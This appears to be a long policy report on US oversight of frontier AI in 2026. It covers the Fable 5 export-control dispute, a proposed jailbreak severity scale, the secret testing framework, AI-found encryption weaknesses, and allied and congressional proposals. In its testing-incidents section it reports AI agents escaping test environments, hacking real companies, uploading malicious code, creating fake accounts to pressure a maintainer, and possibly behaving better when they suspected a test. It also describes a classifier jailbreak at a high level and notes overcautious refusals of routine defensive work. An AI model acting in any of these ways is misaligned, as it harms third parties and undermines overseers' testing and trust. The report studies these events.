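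Sacks gave the fullest public statement of the administration's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks claimed that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Administration officials also told the network that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable to access the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A White House spokesperson called the jailbreak "very serious" but said the details were classified, according to *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*.

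Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller and cheaper than Fable. Anthropic concluded that the method had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos.

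Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but outside experts broadly supported it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Moussouris said of the researchers' report, "It's not a jailbreak," and argued that they had asked the kind of questions that network defenders need answered.

Still, Amazon's researchers may not have obtained everything the method could yield. The model behind Fable's classifiers was much better at hacking than Haiku, so the same weakness in its safeguards could have been more dangerous. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they had not passed the level set by Mythos.

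Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful ones. Its classifiers are meant to block the last two groups, and as a safety margin they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic replied that Amazon's method got Fable to answer requests inside this margin but not to do anything the classifiers existed to prevent. The company calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which would produce one kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak, which would produce many kinds. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable by 30 June.

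Testers could have settled much of this disagreement by using Amazon's method to give Fable hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot. The administration's fears would have been justified if Fable had performed like Mythos 5, and Anthropic would have been right about the method's limits if Fable had refused or done no better than Opus 4.8. CAISI and the NSA both had specialists who could have designed such a test, but no public account describes one.

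### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

The administration objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official also claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied this, telling Fox Business that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and had never refused to fix anything.

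Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the phone calls, but the deadline is easier to judge. Training and testing a new classifier in 90 minutes would have been extremely difficult, so Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models. The government might reasonably have wanted them offline while specialists examined the report, since losing Fable for a few days would be justified if it prevented a serious attack. But Anthropic says officials asked for this without giving it any details of the threat. The company had received only verbal evidence when it published its statement that night.

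The two sides also had different standards for safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many AI security experts believe that every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreaks. If the government had withdrawn every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would have had to withdraw them all. When Anthropic launched Fable, it said that perfect protection was probably impossible. It aimed to make serious jailbreaks hard to find, watch for misuse and shut down attacks quickly.

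### A scale for jailbreaks

There was no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) compares it to the scoring system that security specialists use for software flaws. The proposal has four criteria, two about what an attacker gains and two about how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The last column of the table applies them to Amazon's method.

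| Criterion | A high score means | Amazon's method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts much more help than existing tools do | Low, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Fairly low: Fable found flaws and wrote one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little skill and few attempts | Medium: Anthropic called the method simple, but Moussouris described a process with several stages |
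| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or learn the technique | High: the requests resembled ordinary questions about defence |

Anthropic's proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores, and the choice of method can greatly change the result. If each criterion is scored from 0 to 3 and Amazon's jailbreak receives 0, 1, 2 and 3, adding the scores gives 6 out of 12, a moderate risk. Multiplying them gives zero, which makes sense if a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is harmless no matter how easily people can find it.

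If the administration was right that the method gave access to Fable's full hacking abilities, the first two scores would both rise to 3, for a total of 11 out of 12 and a product of 54 out of 81. The two sides could have used the scale to see where they disagreed, but someone would still have had to test the method to find the right score. AI companies have a reason to prefer low scores for their own models, so a government using the scale would need its own testers for at least the first criterion.

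### The way back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday 16 June but continued almost daily. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June, the same day OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. He allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Lutnick did not mention Fable. Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", and Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were adequate for these partners, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return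 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable. According to Anthropic, it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). But Anthropic says that the information Fable might give when the classifier fails is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts could attract the company's attention.

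The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, some security professionals were already complaining that Fable refused routine defensive work, and the change would probably make this worse.

CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI could not easily confirm or qualify this in public because the administration had, earlier that month, stopped it from publishing its assessments. If Anthropic's report is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. That would support Anthropic's claim that the June order was an overreaction, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have a weakness that needs urgent repair.

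Lutnick withdrew all the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned to users the next day. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and address them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to have its technical staff help government testers and to provide computing power for government research. It said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.

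These promises resemble the voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic made them while Commerce was blocking its best products. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The promises did not bind any other company.

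### Would specialists have decided differently?

The staffing problems that auditors had found at BIS explain little about the June order, because the government had people at CAISI and the NSA who understood hacking and knew Anthropic's models. Officials needed to ask those specialists whether Amazon's method could produce more dangerous results, and wait for an answer. Lutnick sent his letter the day after Jassy called Bessent.

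Giving specialists more influence might not have prevented the order. If the Washington Post's report is right, the NSA wanted export controls before Amazon had found anything, so an order drafted by the NSA could have come sooner, and it might also have been better explained. The classified details may contain good evidence for the administration's position, in which case Anthropic missed the real danger in its comparison with weaker models. CAISI might have reached a different conclusion from the NSA, since a standards institute and a spy agency have different information and different ideas about acceptable risk. Without either agency's analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether Lutnick followed expert advice, ignored it or never received any.

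Specialists could more clearly have improved the remedy. The problem was a weakness in Fable's classifiers, which Anthropic eventually fixed by training another classifier. An export licence depends on a user's nationality, which doesn't affect whether a jailbreak works. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a trusted process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. For example, the government could order a company to repair a safeguard by a deadline and have CAISI test the result.

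Kessler was less troubled by the lack of such a procedure. At the July hearing, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules on frontier models. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

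## July to December 2026: a secret framework and its first tests

On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework Trump had ordered in June for testing frontier models, but it did not publish the text. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from brief remarks by officials and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

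The government influenced one release before the framework existed. On 26 June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the company said it had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities and was limiting the launch "at their request". OpenAI also told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

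Officials asked OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6, although Executive Order 14409 gives them no say in when a model is released to the public. The NSA did not have to set its threshold until 1 August, so outsiders cannot tell what standard the model had to meet or which agency decided that it had met it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the system is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's products off the market. This is a plausible motive, but OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It sells to the government, the delay lasted only 12 days, and the partners could use the time to look for flaws in their own software.

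### What officials have disclosed

A White House official said the framework was ready by its deadline and talks on next steps had begun, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Companies can volunteer their models for tests of hacking ability. The White House did not disclose how it would measure this ability or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The text was still secret when CBS News checked on 10 September. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

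Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for government review on agreed security terms, and that officials included a clause under which nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. The White House also told major developers in August that the tests would exclude open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

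Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. An unnamed source familiar with the discussions said the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which China does not care about. But the exclusion also covers American companies, so a developer whose model was close to the NSA's threshold could avoid a review by publishing the weights, even though it would then lose control of the model.

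"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an industry event in August. He mentioned many conversations with frontier companies but did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government system or receive one for security testing. An analyst who summarises documents with GPT-5.6 has access to it but learns little about whether the model could hack a power company. Kosiba's remark therefore doesn't show how many models the agency has assessed.

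### What unnamed sources add

Anonymous accounts describe a much more forceful system. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" but does not identify them or explain what was wrong with them.

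If this is right, the government is running something close to the licensing system that Trump's order disclaims. But a source might also say "rejected" when a company changed its plans after advice from officials. The three publicly documented cases, GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's two models, all predate the framework.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may need to review powerful models before release and keep some methods secret. She compares the framework with older export controls, which gave companies public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. She also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that have early access to models.

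De Mooy proposes letting developers release a model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific law to stop them. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures would not help an attacker and would show whether officials had really rejected several models.

Secrecy could also affect allies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI has often tested American models before release, so such a restriction could remove the outside tester that has published the most about them.

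### Tests that reached real computers

Several hacking tests went wrong in the months around the framework's completion. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. CNN's August article *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* described a similar case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

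Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, where programmers download code for their own projects.

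Anthropic blamed the faulty connection only in part. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

UK AISI's accident was different because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. It had also switched off the safeguards against hacking. During the July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

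UK AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have held back because they suspected a test rather than because they were more careful.

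These accidents resulted from normal testing methods, such as removing safeguards and allowing internet access. Even a small risk adds up over many runs. If each run had a 1 in 200 chance of reaching a real system, a test with 122 runs, like UK AISI's in July, would have about a 46 per cent chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.995¹²² ≈ 0.46).

Testers can avoid this by cutting the connection, but then they cannot see how a model would use the internet in an attack. They could instead copy some websites onto a closed network, or send all traffic through a program that allows only approved addresses. Before the test starts, someone who did not design it should check the barriers, because the designers may share a mistaken assumption about what the model can reach.

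This is an argument for letting intelligence agencies run the riskiest tests. In a classified facility cut off from the internet, a model could not have uploaded anything to a public repository. But secrecy might stop outsiders from learning about an accident inside the government's own networks. UK AISI published enough about its mistake for other testers to avoid it.

The accidents also showed that a model that attacks recklessly when its target may be real could do more damage than a more skilled model that stops to check. A test of hacking ability can miss this difference. The order selects models by ability alone, so it would not cover a reckless model that scored just below the threshold.

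In October, Trump gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). This "Super Intelligence Force" is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

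### A customer that is also in court

The Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic for most of 2026. After rejecting the company's limits on military uses of Claude, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger the systems that depend on them.

The government made two designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

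Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument is hard to reconcile with its demands in June, when officials wanted Anthropic to repair Fable's safeguards quickly. The company could do so only because it controlled the model. If a supplier cannot change its model, it cannot fix a jailbreak any more than it can interfere with a military operation. The Pentagon could answer that it needs more control over software used in war than a member of the public needs over a chatbot.

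The NSA has continued to use Anthropic's technology under special exceptions. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported in August that the agency was experimenting with versions of Mythos. Current and former officials said it was using them to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the models could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute in June.

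The NSA therefore has two interests in a model that its Director must assess. As a user, it benefits from early access, so it has a reason to set the threshold low enough to cover more models. It is also part of the Defense Department, which is defending the designation in court, so it might find it convenient to emphasise the dangers of Anthropic's products. No public evidence shows that either interest has influenced an assessment, but the framework's secrecy makes such influence hard to detect.

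Using a model also makes the NSA a better judge of it. Staff who have worked with Mythos for months will know things about its abilities that a tester could miss in 30 days. The government could keep this advantage by having CAISI assess the same models separately and record where it disagrees with the NSA, since CAISI is neither fighting Anthropic in court nor looking for weaknesses in foreign networks.

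### A discovery about encryption

In December, the government announced a danger that tests on practice networks would not have measured. Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A better way of solving one of these problems weakens the encryption that depends on it wherever it is used, even if the software contains no mistakes.

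On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

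The NSA also published guidance recommending longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a possible stopgap for systems that could not switch yet. The agency told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government had never approved for these networks, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare".

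Many people confused the warning with research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The research described a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

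In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government, then consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

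According to VandeHei, the private discussions began in the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. The companies told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. They had not cracked the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

This can be true of a weakness that poses no immediate threat. Suppose the best attack on a cipher takes 2¹¹² steps, and an AI model finds one that takes 2⁹². A computing cluster that performs 10²⁰ steps per second, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would need about 1.6 million years for the old attack and about 19 months for the new one. Few organisations could afford this, and they would use it only on very valuable secrets. But another improvement by the same factor would reduce the time to less than a minute.

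### The reported request to pause

On 3 December, the New York Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

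The NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026). This could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one narrow field, so the two accounts do not entirely contradict each other.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a request in their statement but defended the research. They argued that cryptographers learn to trust a system by repeatedly trying to break it, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a prominent cryptographer, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

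The disagreement depends partly on how likely other companies are to make the same discoveries. If only two companies could make them, a pause might give everyone else time to switch to safer encryption. But two companies had already found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. If so, a pause would delay only the companies willing to tell the government what they found.

The order's 30-day period depends on a planned release, so the framework was not designed for this situation. In July, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, had argued that companies should disclose sufficiently capable systems at any stage of development. The encryption case supports that argument, because a company can learn something dangerous from a model it never sells.

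### What the NSA could add

Organisations other than the NSA could check the mathematics. Anthropic had shown its lattice research to outside cryptographers before publishing it for anyone to examine. University researchers could also have judged the secret discoveries if they had seen them.

Intelligence agencies are better placed to judge the consequences. They know which classified systems use the affected algorithms and how much computing power hostile states may have, and they may also know what those states have already collected. The NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later, so a method that becomes practical in 2030 could expose a message sent in 2026. A standards institute could not estimate this danger without secret intelligence.

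The agencies also have a secure way to warn allies. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

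Britain's confirmation comes from a named official, Whitehouse, who can be held accountable for it. But Britain did not make the discovery independently, and Whitehouse did not explain how the NCSC had checked the American information.

### What the public must take on trust

People outside the government and the companies do not know which algorithms are affected, how much easier the attacks have become or whether any state already uses them. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, published one short statement on 3 December without technical details. The NSA supplied the most useful technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it.

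That distrust is reasonable, because the NSA could exploit a weakness in encryption before others can protect themselves, as it could with a software flaw. If the agency did ask the companies to confine their research to a small team working closely with it, this would protect the findings from theft but also give the agency early knowledge of each new weakness. In this case, the NSA did warn the public, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

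Outsiders don't have the details, but they can look at what people who have them are doing. The companies and governments have announced very different timetables for switching to post-quantum encryption.

| Systems | Time for the switch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| US classified and military networks | "Immediately accelerate" |
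| US government systems of high value or impact | 2030 for encryption keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| Other US government systems | 2035 |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish the switch several years later. They are paying to speed it up, which is better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously than a statement would be. The governments set their dates for civilian systems before the December announcement. In its notice responding to the American warning, the NCSC advised urgent action but referred organisations to its existing timetable.

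The difference has several possible explanations. Two technology companies can change their systems faster than a whole government can, and may have more to lose from stolen model weights. The NCSC may also have concluded that the danger to most organisations is years away. A hospital deciding whether to replace its equipment in 2027 or 2030 cannot tell which explanation is right. When journalists asked Whitehouse why the details were secret, he said that was a question "for NSA".

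## Other ways to divide the work: allied governments and proposals in Congress

Britain, the European Union and members of Congress have tried or proposed other ways to combine technical knowledge with power over AI companies. Five tests help to compare them:

- subject expertise: whether the people judging a model understand weapons and hacking
- access to secrets: whether they can compare its answers with classified information
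- legal power: whether a company has to cooperate
- independence: whether the judges are free of the companies, and of officials with another interest in the result
- public accountability: whether outsiders can find out what they decided and why.

### Britain: influence without legal power

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as part of its science and technology ministry. The institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. It gets access to secret knowledge mainly through partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer.

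UK AISI tests models, tells their makers about weaknesses and publishes many of its results, as it did for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It cannot block a release. If its testers had judged Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 to be serious, they could have warned Anthropic and British ministers, but Anthropic would have decided what to do.

The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of mostly American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June order covered all foreign nationals, which, as written, included UK AISI's British staff. A British law requiring companies to give the institute access would not have helped, because Anthropic would still have needed an American licence.

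Companies may also be more willing to show the institute their models' flaws because it has no power to punish them. Its findings still feed into the work of British regulators, who have legal powers, Transformer reports.

### The EU: legal power without an intelligence service

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office in early 2024 and said in May of that year that the office would have more than 140 staff. Unlike UK AISI, the office is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, The Next Web reported. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

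These powers cover American companies that sell in Europe. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the AI agents that had escaped from their tests. By October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the act exempts research. The Commission could answer that a test is no longer just research once a model breaks into someone else's computers.

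The AI Office also has less access to secret information that would help it judge the companies' answers. The EU has no equivalent of the NSA or GCHQ, so the office depends on what member states choose to share. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and they could run hacking tests like UK AISI's. But they could not know whether a hostile state already used a model's method of attack unless a national agency told them.

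Germany may provide some of this knowledge. Its National Security Council, a group of senior ministers chaired by the Chancellor, adopted plans for an AI security institute in June 2026. The council includes the defence and interior ministers, so the institute may be able to reach people with classified knowledge more easily than the AI Office can. But only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If German testers found a dangerous ability, they would have to persuade the Commission to act under those rules, perhaps by sharing secrets with its officials, who serve all 27 member countries.

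### A review office with borrowed specialists

In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. Eight agencies, including the NSA, the NNSA, CISA and BIS, would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year, whereas CAISI can only ask for such help. The senators also proposed a budget of $50 million and up to 50 posts outside the federal pay scales.

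The office would have designed a test for CBRN and hacking risks. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to run the test and send the office the results. The office would have had up to 90 days to review them and could have banned the release if the safeguards were inadequate. It would have had to explain any ban, and the developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary.

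The senators also chose to measure uplift against what a person could do without access to any model above the computing threshold, so developers could not have hidden a large total increase in danger by comparing each new model with the last one.

Delay is the main drawback. Two reviews and an appeal could have taken 270 days, and UK AISI estimates that the best open models need less time than that to catch up at hacking. The senators also defined deployment to include any access outside the developer's custody, so the rules would have covered giving a model to software companies that wanted to use it to repair their products.

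In the bill's defence, reviews were optional, and nothing in it expressly barred a developer from releasing a model during a review. But a developer could therefore have published a model's weights before the office finished, and a later ban could not have recalled them. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

### Testing at the Energy Department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require the Energy Department to set up a programme of classified tests of AI models within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

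The department has more scientists than any other candidate. Its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the NNSA has classified computing facilities, according to the findings in an earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*. But Hawley and Blumenthal also want to test for deception by models and for harm to civil liberties and labour markets, which weapons scientists are less qualified to judge.

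The two senators' bill would not let the department reject a model because of its test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test. Fable would have stayed on the market in June as long as Anthropic was taking part in the programme. The department would report its findings to the developer and, within 360 days of enactment, recommend permanent rules to Congress.

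Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already a form of regulation and would certainly grow. But the senators' bill would end the programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department could not change which models it covered without Congress's approval. The objection that the bill provides no new money is harder to answer, because the scientists who would run the tests already have other work.

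The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under that version, private auditors would do the routine assessments and the Commerce Secretary would handle emergencies.

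According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the audits would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each developer would have to hire an auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even if only the company was using it.

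The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve CBRN or cyber weapons, certain crimes that the model commits without human oversight, or the model's escape from human control.

If Lutnick had used this power against Fable on 12 June, he would have had to describe the danger and state what would get the order lifted. Unless the risk was too urgent, he would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing that day, he would have had until 12 July to decide the case. The order would have lapsed by 19 July unless he made it final. Anthropic would have received better reasons but might have waited longer than the 18 days the real order lasted. It could not have gone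 to court until the order was final, except on constitutional grounds.

The bill does less to bring in specialists. The Secretary would have to consult only the new Under Secretary, whom he appoints and whose advice he could ignore. He would not have to consult the NSA, the NNSA or CAISI. Even for a final order, he would need a technical assessment only if his department had already published relevant methods. Congress could fix this by requiring a written opinion from the agency with the most expertise in the danger at issue.

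The bill's wording could also have affected the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak. The bill excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, but it does not count other general-purpose AI models as places to find it. Anthropic therefore could not have used this exclusion just by showing that its small Haiku model could write the same exploit. It could still have argued that Fable's help fell outside the bill's definition of a weapons risk because that help was already "publicly available".

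Emergency orders would become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Commerce Secretary might still be able to issue another order like the one in June by giving a different reason, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the model.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises the July bill for leaving out protection for whistleblowers and for overriding state laws on AI safety. Developers would also choose their own auditors, who might be reluctant to risk losing a large client. Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over most disasters they failed to foresee. However, they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time.

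The House referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, because OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Committees passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

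Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version by early December, but the two were still talking.

### A kill switch at Homeland Security

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those models. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through an agency director (apparently the head of CISA), could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

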